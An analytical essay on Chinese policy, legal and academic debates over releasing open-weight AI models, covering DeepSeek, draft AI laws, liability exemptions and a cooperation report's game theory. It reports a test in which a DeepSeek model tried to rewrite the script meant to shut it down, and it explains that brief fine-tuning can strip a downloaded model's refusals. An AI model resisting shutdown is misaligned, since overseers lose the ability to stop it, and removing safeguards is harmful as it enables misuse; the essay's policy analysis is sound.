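# Chinese think-tank arguments on open-source AI: safety, sovereignty and access

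## What open-weight models are and who writes about them in China

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Many leading Chinese developers release their models this way, whereas the best-known American companies mostly keep theirs on their own servers and sell access. Since 2023, Chinese universities, research institutes and policy bodies have written extensively about how far open release should go. They weigh the danger that criminals will misuse such models, or that people will lose control of them, against cheap access for developing countries, freedom from foreign suppliers and faster innovation.

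In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. They include the start-up DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025; the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; and the non-profit Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

### What a download allows

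A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers. Each number, called a weight or parameter, sets how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Training adjusts these numbers until the network gives useful answers. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) likens the model to a brain and the weights to hundreds of billions of values wired inside it. The finished file costs almost nothing to copy, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of scientists, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

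Users of a closed model never receive that file. They type into an app, or their programs send requests through an interface (an API), and the company can filter the questions and answers, keep a record of both and close users' accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a scale of seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models published with all their data and code. In the middle of the scale, some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, that is, train it further on their own examples, but only on the company's machines, where the company can monitor them. From the next level on, customers have the weights.

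Someone who has the weights can run the model offline, so a hospital or ministry need not send its records to anyone. They can also fine-tune the model without asking the developer, and share the result. The developer may also take part, as when Alibaba worked with the organisation AI Singapore on Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a version of Alibaba's Qwen for Southeast Asian languages. Users can also remove the model's refusals. A released model normally declines certain requests, such as for help with a weapon, but it learned to do so in training, and more training can undo this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which a small number of harmful examples was enough, and notes that an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. Even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken the refusals, so a user may remove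 them unintentionally.

Not everyone can do these things with the strongest models, because the most capable ones can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Tse and colleagues agree, and hold that at the frontier the danger of malicious retraining lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But they add that a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the altered model, which people with far less skill can then download and run. Expensive hardware therefore only slows the spread of misuse, and how much depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper.

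### Why nobody can take a release back

A company can open a closed model later, but it cannot withdraw weights it has already published, because it does not know who has copies and cannot reach them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the page, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved the file still has it and can post it elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix in an open-weight model, because the developer can only publish a new version and hope that people switch, while the provider of a closed model can correct it once for every user.

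Licences restrain the use of open models only weakly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the American company Meta, whose licence prohibited military use of its open models but whose models were allegedly used in Chinese military work anyway. Chinese companies now publish many of their models with hardly any conditions. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits nearly everything.

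The developer can also no longer see what people do with the model. Requests do not pass through its servers, so it has no records to check for abuse and no accounts to suspend. Tse and colleagues discuss hidden marks that would let an investigator trace an altered model to its source, but such marks are harder to maintain in open weights than behind an API. No one else has complete data on how the model is used either. Meinhardt and colleagues explain that researchers rely on indirect measures, chiefly download counts, the number of altered versions on Hugging Face, and traffic through services such as OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many different models.

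Chinese accounts of the success of open models rest on the same measures. People's Daily reports more than ten billion downloads of Chinese models, as counted by the industry ministry, and 119.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of weekly traffic on OpenRouter in mid-November 2026. Neither figure measures total use. A downloaded file may lie unused or serve a million people, and OpenRouter's figures leave out copies run on private machines, which is the use a regulator would most want to know about. Investigators for the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy, but found much of that use hard to track.

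Chinese regulators have somewhat more control within China. Webster notes that China has unusually developed rules for AI services hosted there, and that identity checks and surveillance would probably expose anyone who used a private model to reach a large audience in the country. These measures help little with a model that a company runs internally on its own computers, and not at all with one running abroad.

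### What Chinese authors mean by kaiyuan

The Chinese word for open source is kaiyuan (开源). It has an established meaning in software, where developers publish code under a licence that lets others read, change and redistribute it. The term fits AI models poorly because their weights are produced using training data and code that most developers don't release. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, regards weights alone as only a fraction of what full accountability requires. James Landay, a computer scientist quoted in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), calls publishing weights "open distribution".

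In Chinese reports, *kaiyuan* ("open source") models usually means models with open weights, as People's Daily tells its readers. The official slogan "open source and openness", which President Xi Jinping repeated in July 2026, is older than the models it now describes. Webster traces it to a 2017 national plan, where it meant sharing technical advances in general. Some Chinese scholars find the current usage unsatisfactory. *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights*, an article in a Chinese university journal, complains that Chinese models depart from the open-source tradition in their legal character and licence terms, so the name no longer fits.

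The distinction matters because the benefits claimed for kaiyuan depend on which parts of a model are released. Users need only the weights to run a model locally, adapt it and keep using it if a foreign supplier withdraws. To repeat the training, or find out which data shaped the model's behaviour, they also need the data and the code. Showing that Chinese models bring independence therefore does not show that they are transparent, but the two claims are easy to confuse when kaiyuan covers both kinds of release.

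### Misuse, loss of control and marginal risk

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. For example, a gang might remove the refusals from a downloaded model and use it to write fraudulent emails. Because the model runs on the gang's own computers, no provider can watermark the text or cut off access. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes a warning in a Chinese government-guided safety framework that open models will make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'"

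Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a small-scale version in a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would have shut it down 40 per cent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 per cent of the time with them.

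Whether open release makes loss of control more likely is disputed. Tse and colleagues, several of whom work at Concordia AI, left loss of control out of their framework because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. The shutdown test seems to be at least a candidate for such evidence, although one test of one model will not settle the question. A downloaded copy comes without the provider's filters, so the higher figure is the relevant one unless the user installs filters.

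Marginal risk is the harm an open release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. If a new model explains a known method of attack no better than a model that people downloaded a year ago, its marginal risk in that respect is close to zero, even if the explanation is alarming. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek adopted a test of this kind, under which it will compare each candidate for open release with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones.

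The idea is sensible, but much depends on what a release is compared with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that if developers compare each release only with the one before, a long series of small, acceptable increases in danger can add up to a large one. Comparing an open model with a closed one makes open release look safer than it is if the comparison ignores the closed provider's ability to refuse requests and expel users. Even if the two models are equally capable, criminals don't have the same access to the closed one.

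### The two meanings of anquan

English distinguishes safety from security, but Chinese ordinarily uses anquan (安全) for both. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) separates the two using a distinction from the researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. A self-driving car that misjudges a bend has a safety problem, while one whose software an intruder has altered has a security problem, which may then cause a safety problem. Zhao, who teaches at Wuhan University, fears that reviewers who write anquan for both will check for accidents and forget to ask about attackers. He proposes that engineers use another word, anbao (安保), for security, while keeping the names of existing laws and standards unchanged.

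Official usage of *anquan* also covers political security. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require anquan assessments, which *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes as mainly concerned with preventing politically sensitive content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is harsher, calling key parts of the state's view "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The assessment a model has passed may therefore have nothing to do with weapons or shutdown scripts. Similarly, Webster notes that "control" in Xi's warnings about loss of control covers more than an AI system going rogue.

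Because anquan can mean either security or safety, both sides of the debate on open weights can appeal to it. *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* lists the defence of anquan and sovereignty among China's reasons for publishing weights. Here anquan means security, since a country that holds the weights does not depend on a foreign company's goodwill. Those who want limits on release also appeal to anquan, but they mean safety from what the model might do or help someone do. The two claims are compatible, because a model can make a state more secure while making the public less safe.

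### Who writes the reports

Most of the bodies that publish on the subject belong to the state, though to different parts of it.

| Type | Examples | Who directs or funds it |
|---|---|---|
| State academies | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences; Chinese Academy of Sciences | The State Council (China's cabinet), from the state budget |
| Ministry institutes | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
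| University centres | Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Fudan universities | State universities under the Ministry of Education, with Party officials in their leadership |
| Company research arms | AliResearch; ModelScope, a model-sharing platform | Alibaba, in both cases |
| Independent institutes | Concordia AI | Its own management; it describes itself as an independent social enterprise |

State-owned institutions do not all hold the same opinion. *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models in era of artificial intelligence* (Zheng and Li, 2025), published in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sets out advantages and drawbacks of both open and closed models. Singer and colleagues write that university research stays in line with national objectives, but that professors are also a main channel through which new policy ideas reach the leadership. Xue Lan,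 who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua, advises the State Council. His colleague Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that without action humans would "be eliminated" by AI. CAICT tests models for dangers, while its parent ministry promotes the industry that makes them.

The companies have a more obvious interest in open release. Alibaba's *Why Open Weight?* presents it as a public benefit that spares small firms the cost of training. This is true, but Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and people who build on Qwen may well rent it. Independence is also a matter of degree. Concordia AI wrote its open-weight framework with Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models, and its general risk framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Even the government-guided framework that Sheehan and Singer discuss lists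 Alibaba and Huawei among its contributors.

When an organization's ministry promotes open release, or its parent company profits from it, the organization's praise of open release probably reflects what the sponsor wants argued and is weak evidence that release is safe. A warning that goes against the sponsor's interest deserves more weight, although a regulator's institute may have its own reasons for wanting more control.

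## How DeepSeek changed the argument, 2023 to mid-2025

In May 2023 China's State Council announced that it would work towards an artificial intelligence law. By April 2024 two groups of legal scholars had published complete drafts of their own, and each had to decide what the publisher of an open model should be liable for when someone uses it to do harm. The scholars had made their main concessions to open source before DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models the following winter. Chinese commentators began to treat open models as a source of national strength only after those releases.

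### Open source as a legal problem

In 2023, Chinese companies that wanted to build on an open model often chose a foreign one. Duan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *生成式人工智能*, a note on generative AI from the law firm Han Kun, use the example of a product based on Meta's LLaMA. They credit open source with much of generative AI's rapid development. But they explain that Meta restricted how LLaMA could be used, and that a company that broke its terms ran several kinds of legal risk. They advise developers to proceed carefully. In their account, a Chinese firm gets an open model from an American supplier, on the supplier's conditions.

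Government policy offered such firms little help. The 2017 slogan "open source and openness" did not settle who pays when a shared model causes damage.

The first of the two drafts, known as the Model Law, came from a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in August 2023. Zhou Hui, of the academy's law institute, played a prominent part in it. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* treats it as a scholars' proposal, distinct from any eventual government draft. DigiChina's English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), mentions open source once, in an article on computing infrastructure that encourages universities, institutes and companies to build open-source platforms and communities. The article offers no relief from liability.

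The duties that Model Law 1.0 sets for foundation models, the large general models on which others build products, suit closed models much better than open ones. Developers would have to stop serving businesses that seriously broke the law, and suspend or withdraw a product with a dangerous fault until they had dealt with it. A company that has published its weights can do neither for copies people have already downloaded. If it neglected its duties and its AI caused harm, it would owe compensation unless it could prove that it was not at fault. Giving the model away would probably not have removed these duties, because the draft also counts those who serve the public without a commercial purpose as providers. Taken literally, the draft would have made publishing a major model legally risky, which the drafters probably did not intend, since they wanted more open-source communities.

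### The exemptions of spring 2024

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) took a very different line that March in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, usually called the Scholars' Draft. The group included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and Cheng Ying, an engineer at the ministry institute CAICT. Three of the draft's articles deal directly with open source.

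Article 19 commits the state to promoting an open-source ecosystem and encourages companies to publish "software source code, hardware designs, and application services". The list omits model weights, so it suits ordinary software better than AI.

Article 90 concerns harm done with products built on a foundation model. If a lender builds a loan-scoring service on another company's model and uses it to cheat borrowers, the lender is liable. If the other company knew or should have known about the fraud and took no action, it is "jointly and severally" liable, so a borrower can claim the whole sum from either of them. This joint liability "does not apply in cases where the foundation model is an open-source model", so borrowers can then sue only the lender.

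Article 95 goes further and exempts free and open-source AI from the law entirely, along with private use and scientific research.

The exemptions therefore protect whoever publishes the model, while a business that builds a paid service on it stays fully liable. They have no conditions, so the publisher does not have to test the model, warn users about it or restrict its use. For other developers, Article 93 reduces penalties only if they run an effective compliance system and cooperate with investigators. The criminal law and China's other AI rules would still apply to the publisher.

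The two exemptions overlap. If Article 95 exempts free open-source AI from the law, the publisher of a free model does not need Article 90. Article 90 matters only for open-source models that Article 95 does not cover, perhaps because the developer charges for them. The draft also does not define "open-source", so a court would have to decide whether a model released as weights without data or code qualifies.

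A more serious gap is that Article 95 would apparently release an open model from two of the draft's duties, however capable the model was. One duty requires yearly risk assessments for foundation models above a certain size. The other requires developers of artificial general intelligence, defined as AI with broad cognitive abilities, to report safety assessments to the regulator. The European Union's AI Act, which negotiators settled in the same months, also exempts open-source systems, but not for high-risk uses, and it keeps obligations on the most powerful general models.

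The best defence of Article 90 is that it would be unfair to punish a developer for failing to stop what it cannot stop. This is sound for anything that happens after release, but much less convincing for the decision to release. A developer that cannot recall a model has more reason than others to test it first, and an unconditional exemption removes one incentive to do so. The graded-release proposals that Chinese lawyers put forward in 2026 would tie publication to review.

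In April 2024 the Academy of Social Sciences group also made its model law more favourable to open source. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reports that version 2.0 added detail on open-source AI, and quotes the economist Liu Gang, who welcomed its proposal for open-source communities with guidelines for companies. But *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) kept the first version's licensing system, with its "negative list" of AI products that nobody may develop or offer without a permit. The Scholars' Draft has no such list; it lets developers start work freely and adds duties once the authorities designate a system as critical.

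Articles by the leading scholars help explain the difference. *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (Zhou 2024), an article on the safety risks of foundation models, treats the companies that run the models as the key to controlling them. These companies can find faults and adjust the model, and any fault they miss passes into every product built on it. The obstacles Zhou Hui lists include the companies' self-interest and their shortage of computing power for tests. This reasoning works well for a closed model, but it holds for an open-weight model only until release.

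Zhang Linghan (2024), in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?"), argues that the law should aim to promote development. Zhang also calls AI a key field of international competition, in both technology and rules. Rivalry with other countries was therefore part of the legal debate months before R1, though the point was about AI in general. The journal editors who introduced *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a forum in which both scholars took part, observed that most scholars now wanted an AI law but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules.

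### What V3 and R1 showed

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. To make R1, DeepSeek trained V3 further by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming, and R1 reasons at length before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 79.2 per cent for OpenAI's o1, the best-known reasoning model of the time. *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* (Wu 2025), an essay from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' software institute on the lessons of DeepSeek, also puts the new models level with OpenAI's.

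The reported cost caused as much surprise as the performance. DeepSeek's technical report puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the final training run. It excludes salaries and, as the report acknowledges, earlier research and trial runs. It is therefore not comparable with estimates of the full cost of developing a leading model, though V3 was still cheap to train by the standards of its time.

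This mattered in China because chips were scarce. The United States had restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips since October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800 for the Chinese market, which exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the restricted models, but Washington stopped sales of that too in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and reduced the computing power it needed partly through the model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each word fragment it processes. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which take up less memory.

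Wu calls this 以软补硬, making up for hardware with software, and concludes that low-cost training breaks the blockade on high-end computing power. That is only partly true. DeepSeek showed that a Chinese company could compete with the leading AI companies using inferior chips, but the chips were American, and DeepSeek had them because the controls at first left a gap. Efficient methods also help companies that have plenty of chips, and once DeepSeek had published its methods, American companies could apply them on far larger machines.

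DeepSeek's licensing became less restrictive between V3 and R1. It first released V3's weights under its own licence, which allowed commercial use but prohibited some applications, including military ones. It released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such prohibitions. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama and trained on R1's answers, that could run on much cheaper machines. A Chinese developer who wanted a strong open model no longer needed to consider Meta's licence terms.

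Low cost, high performance and open release are separate achievements, though much of the Chinese commentary treats them as one. A company could have kept an equally cheap and capable model private. Open release itself let outsiders check the performance of DeepSeek's model and let Chinese hospitals, schools and government offices install it within weeks.

### Open source as national strength

On 22 February 2025 the state-run Science and Technology Daily published *Open Source Propels Global AI Innovation* (Yu, 2025), an opinion article that took DeepSeek's success as proof of "China's leading role in the global democratization of AI". Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* reports that Zhou Hongyi, a deputy in the national legislature and the head of the software company 360, said at the legislature's annual session in March that DeepSeek's open-source strategy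 was helping to turn China from a follower in AI into a leader. Less than two years earlier, lawyers at Han Kun had been explaining how to avoid problems with an American licence.

Other writers present the models as a challenge to American power. Wang (2025), a philosopher at Fudan University, argues in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* that an early start and abundant capital had long allowed the United States to set the direction of AI. In Wang's view, DeepSeek's performance and free release now put both the American monopoly and American investors' profits in doubt. A May 2025 essay on the news site Huanqiu accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly on everything from chip design to model training, and welcomes open models as a way for many companies to break technical barriers together.

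There are two arguments for why giving a model away would make a country stronger. The first, independence from foreign suppliers, is more solid, although it covers the model and not the chips it runs on. The second is influence. If developers around the world write their tools for Chinese models, the next Chinese model starts with an audience. Wu summarises DeepSeek's method in three steps, one of which is "ecosystem first" (生态优先). *关于构建我国人工智能开源创新生态体系的建议* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Wu co-wrote and which appeared in the same issue of the academy's bulletin, proposes ways to build a national open-source ecosystem.

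In the spring of 2025 there was little evidence of lasting influence. Yu cites the head of Hugging Face, who called R1 the most popular model on the platform. That shows great interest, but interest can fade quickly, and the MIT licence lets users switch to a competitor's model at any time without owing DeepSeek anything.

*以开源通用模型奠定数字社会主义的技术基石* (Xi and Wang, 2025) calls free, open, general-purpose models the technical foundation of "digital socialism". Xi and Wang argue that data is a means of production many people can use at once, so sharing it weakens the basis of private ownership. In their view, open models create a technological commons, while closed ones protect capital. This contrast is too simple, because DeepSeek is itself a private company that grew out of a hedge fund, and its licence allows any other private company to improve R1 and sell the result as a closed product. Releasing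 a model openly also doesn't change who owns the data centres, which are the expensive means of production.

*开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次”* (2025), a policy brief published on a Commerce Ministry website on 1 April, is more practical. It recommends using the open-source trend to make AI cheaper and spread it more evenly. It cites the Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition, which requires complete code, published parameters and a clear account of the training data. DeepSeek did not meet that definition because it published neither its training data nor all of its training code. However, the cheap access the brief recommends does not depend on either.

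Some writers supported openness for reasons other than national advantage. *人工智能模型与开源* proposes that large language models become shared infrastructure maintained by the whole world, and regards open development as an answer to the turn against globalisation. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that open models give China the lead. If the whole world maintains the infrastructure, no country controls it, and a country that wants to keep its lead may one day prefer to withhold its best model. In early 2025 nobody had to choose between the two aims, because DeepSeek was still catching up with OpenAI and gained from openness on either view.

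Companies changed course as well. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, had published some models since 2022 but in 2024 sold its strongest ones only through an API. In April 2025 it released a new series under the MIT licence. Competition is a likely reason, because it is hard to charge much for a closed model when customers can download one of similar quality for free. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces the recent history of China's open-source community from what it calls the "DeepSeek Moment" of January 2025. The change that moment brought at Zhipu was more a return to openness, on a larger scale, than a new approach.

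### Who changed their minds

Hardly anyone changed position because of DeepSeek, at least among the lawyers, though it may have sped up changes already under way. The Scholars' Draft had exempted open-source AI nine months before V3. Zhou Hui's group expanded the open-source provisions of the Model Law in April 2024 and again a year later. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* reported in April 2025 that an updated academic draft would clarify when developers may use copyrighted works to train open-source foundation models. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, June 2025) adds incentives for open source and a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI, while keeping a licensing system that varies with risk.

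Cheng Ying, a CAICT researcher and presumably the same person who helped to write the Scholars' Draft, is a co-author of *全球大模型开源战略的动因、影响与应对策略探析* (Tan, Cheng and Liu 2025). CAICT had earlier helped to write an exemption for open source. This article turns from liability to strategy and treats open source as a field of competition between companies and states. The article credits Alibaba and DeepSeek with setting off a worldwide wave of open releases, and points to support from the European Union, new open models from Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI's announcement that it would follow.

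Most of the new arguments came from new participants. Wu works on software, Wang works on Marxist philosophy, and Yu was writing for a newspaper. They were not drafting an exemption, so they could praise openness without saying who should pay for the damage. Their enthusiasm is good evidence that the public mood had changed, but not that anyone had answered the lawyers' questions. Others were more measured, including Zheng and Li, who wrote in the same issue of the bulletin as Wu and covered regulation in their discussion of the disputes over open and closed models.

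The risk of depending on foreign licences faded because Chinese companies now had strong domestic models on permissive terms. They still depended on the software around the models. The Scholars' Draft had required developers to check open-source frameworks for weaknesses, and Wu's 2025 essay still examines the open-source software supply chain and the infrastructure behind it. Liability also remained an issue, as the safe harbour in Model Law 3.0 shows.

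The legal drafts never contained a developed safety case against open weights, so DeepSeek's success cannot have driven one out. Model Law 1.0 calls for humans always to be able to supervise and control AI, and the Scholars' Draft says general AI should follow human values, but neither addresses whether those aims can still be met once anyone can download the model and retrain it. When Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua universities issued their report on cooperation in July 2025, they therefore had no settled Chinese legal position on dangerous open models to build on.

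## The Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua report of July 2025

Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Open-Source AI* (2025) came out around the World AI Conference, which opened in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Scholars from Shanghai Jiao Tong, Tsinghua and elsewhere drafted the report, which argues that AI advances better when developers share their work than when they keep it to themselves. It supports this with a theory of cooperation, partly borrowed from economics, and a survey of people who use open models. It says much less about what should happen when an open model is dangerous.

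### Who wrote it

Eight people drafted the report. Jia Kai, of Shanghai Jiao Tong's School of International and Public Affairs, is listed first, followed by Zhao Jing of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management. Three others come from the same two schools and one from Beihang University in Beijing. The remaining two, Fu Hongyu and Peng Jingzhi, work for AliResearch, Alibaba's research arm.

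Four senior academics advised on the report. They were Xue Lan, the State Council adviser; Cui Zhiyuan, a political scientist; and two leaders of Jia's school. Cui's faculty page, Tsinghua University's *CUI Zhiyuan*, lists the book *The Dilemma of Invisible Hand Paradigm*, so doubts about competition were not new to the group. Two Shanghai government offices gave guidance, one responsible for industry and the other for regulating the internet. The supporting organisations included the OpenAtom Foundation, which promotes open-source software in China, and ModelScope, the model-sharing platform.

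Alibaba also owns ModelScope, and its cloud business gives it a commercial interest in the report's conclusion. ModelScope, which had more than 70,000 models and 16 million developers in July 2025, would have nothing to offer if companies stopped publishing models. The drafters use ModelScope as their main example of China's open-source community, which they praise for treating all model makers neutrally and equally. They don't mention that Alibaba owns it. This is a reason to check whether they have considered the drawbacks of open release as carefully as the benefits, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

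### Three limits of competition

The drafters define open-source AI broadly, as publishing software, tools, models, datasets and other materials that people can use or develop further. They contrast this with a race in which companies amass data and computing power and keep their results secret. Companies race like this because of the "scaling law", the finding that models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. As the cost of entry rises, smaller companies drop out, leaving a few oligarchs to make slow progress in separate laboratories. The drafters call this "insular vanguardism". They say DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models showed many people that there was another way. They also give three reasons why competition alone is not enough.

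One reason is that spending more does not guarantee a lead, since companies with limited resources have also built very good models. This is true, but it is an argument against hoarding chips, not against competition. DeepSeek learned to use less computing power because it was competing with OpenAI.

They also argue that progress has too many bottlenecks for companies to compete over a single resource. Models that reason about mathematics need libraries of formal rules. Better designs can matter as much as size, such as linear attention, which lets a model relate the parts of a long text with less computation. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has proposed that learning should extend into the hardware. But companies in many industries compete in several areas at once, as carmakers do on price, range and comfort. A better argument would be that no company is likely to lead in every area, so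 each can gain from the others' work.

The last reason is social. The report argues that AI benefits society only when hospitals, factories and schools adopt it, and that adoption on this scale blurs the organisational boundaries that competition depends on. Open weights help adoption, but companies also reach many users by selling access to closed models, and the report does not compare the two.

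They concede that competition has value, so they conclude only that AI also needs cooperation. It does not follow that developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. Developers could cooperate by sharing research papers, safety tests or smaller models, which would satisfy all three reasons.

### What the drafters mean by cooperation

In their theory, cooperation has three elements. "Relationality" (关联性) means that participants recognise how much they depend on one another and consider this when deciding. "Consensus" (共识性) means that they share some beliefs or interests, which cooperation brings out. "Recursion" (递归性) means that each then decides whether to cooperate by putting itself in the others' place, following the Confucian rule not to do to others what you would not want done to yourself.

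A hospital, a chip designer and a model developer might want to build a tool for reading X-rays. None can do it alone (relationality), and all three want it to work (consensus). The developer then publishes its model because it would want the others to publish their work too (recursion). Only this last step leads to open release, because a developer that knows it needs the others and shares their aim could still wait for them to publish first.

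The theory departs from the tradition of open-source software, in which users' freedom comes first and cooperation is a by-product. The drafters think this works poorly for large models, which few people can study or modify on their own, so they make cooperation the goal. Their theory could therefore be easier to reconcile with limits on release than the older one, though they do not draw this conclusion. The freedom to modify a model includes the freedom to remove its refusals, and someone who values cooperation for its results need not defend that freedom in every case.

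They also admit that AI models are too complex and opaque for strangers to build together the way programmers write code together. They conclude from China's experience that models should be easy to get and run. This is sensible, but it describes distribution more than cooperation, since one company makes the model and many people use it.

### From a Nash to a Kantian equilibrium

According to the drafters, recursion moves participants from a "Nash equilibrium" to a "Kantian equilibrium". They define neither term.

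A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each participant, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. The Kantian alternative comes from the economist John Roemer, who applied Kant's imperatives to voluntary contributions to public goods (Roemer and Silvestre 2022, *Kant and Lindahl*). Kant held that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. In the simplest version of Roemer's idea, each participant asks which single choice it would want everyone to make. If they all reach the same answer and act on it, they are in a Kantian equilibrium.

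Let u(x, y) be what a lab receives when it chooses x and the other lab chooses y. The pair (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium if neither lab can gain by changing its choice alone, meaning that u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) for every alternative x′ and the same test holds for the other lab. A common choice s is a simple Kantian equilibrium if neither lab would gain if both switched to the same alternative, meaning that u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, s′) for both labs and every alternative s′.

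The numbers in the following example are invented. Two equally strong labs each decide whether to share or withhold their latest model. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Lab B shares | Lab B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A withholds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shares, A gets 3 by sharing but 4 by withholding, because it can use B's model while keeping its own private. If B withholds, A gets 0 by sharing and 1 by withholding. Whatever B does, A does better by withholding, and B is in the same position. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to withhold and get 1 each, although each lab would get 3 if both shared.

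A lab that reasons in the Kantian way ignores the two cells in which the labs act differently. It shares, because each lab gets 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If both labs reason this way, they get 6 in total instead of 2.

Sharing does not sustain itself, because when both labs share, either can still raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by withholding. The drafters write as if participants will adopt Kantian reasoning once they recognise their interdependence and common interests. But the labs in the example may recognise both and still have a reason to withhold, since Lab A can see that it would gain if both shared and gain more if only Lab B did.

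Real labs are also unequal. Suppose A is the market leader and gets 4 instead of 1 when both withhold, with all other payoffs unchanged. A would now want everyone to withhold, and B would want everyone to share. There is then no simple Kantian equilibrium, and empathy gives them no way to decide whose preference should prevail. Roemer's more elaborate versions can handle unequal participants by having each consider whether they would want everyone to change their contributions by the same proportion. That works for money or effort, but it is hard to apply to a model that a lab either publishes or keeps private.

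Self-interest could also explain the behaviour of Chinese companies in 2025, without any Kantian motive. If publishing a model brings a company cloud customers, or developers who build on its products, the company may gain by publishing regardless of what its competitors do. Sharing is then already a Nash equilibrium. A company that publishes out of self-interest will stop when it no longer gains, while a Kantian one will continue. Economists also often explain cooperation by the threat of retaliation: people share today because others would otherwise refuse to share with them tomorrow. This threat is weak with open weights, because a lab that withholds its own model can still download everyone else's, and the others can punish it only by giving up open release altogether.

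### Harm to people outside the labs

The table shows only the labs' payoffs. Suppose mutual release also harms outsiders by an amount h, for example because criminals use the models for fraud, and mutual withholding does them no harm. The total for everyone is then 6 − h if both labs share and 2 if both withhold, so sharing is better only if h is below 4, the labs' joint gain. If h is 5, sharing leaves a total of 1, but each lab still gets 3, so a Kantian lab that considers only itself and the other lab will share anyway.

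Outsiders may benefit from release too, and the drafters write warmly about ordinary workers who can now use and adapt AI. If b is these benefits, sharing is better as long as h − b is below 4. A supporter of open release could add that h should include only marginal risk. These are good arguments, but they depend on estimates of h and b, and the drafters' theory includes neither. The theory can therefore show that labs would gain from cooperating, but not that everyone else would. Companies that fix prices, for example, also depend on one another and share interests, but their cooperation makes customers pay more.

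The Confucian rule could repair the theory if "others" included the public as well as other developers. A developer who would not want to suffer an attack that a competitor's model made easy would have a reason not to publish such a model. The Kantian answer might then be that every lab should share most of its models and withhold the most dangerous ones.

### The survey

The drafters surveyed China's open-source community with a questionnaire that they advertised on ModelScope's home page and in its developers' group from 14 to 19 July 2025. They received 1,136 valid responses and believe it was the first survey of Chinese participants in open-source AI.

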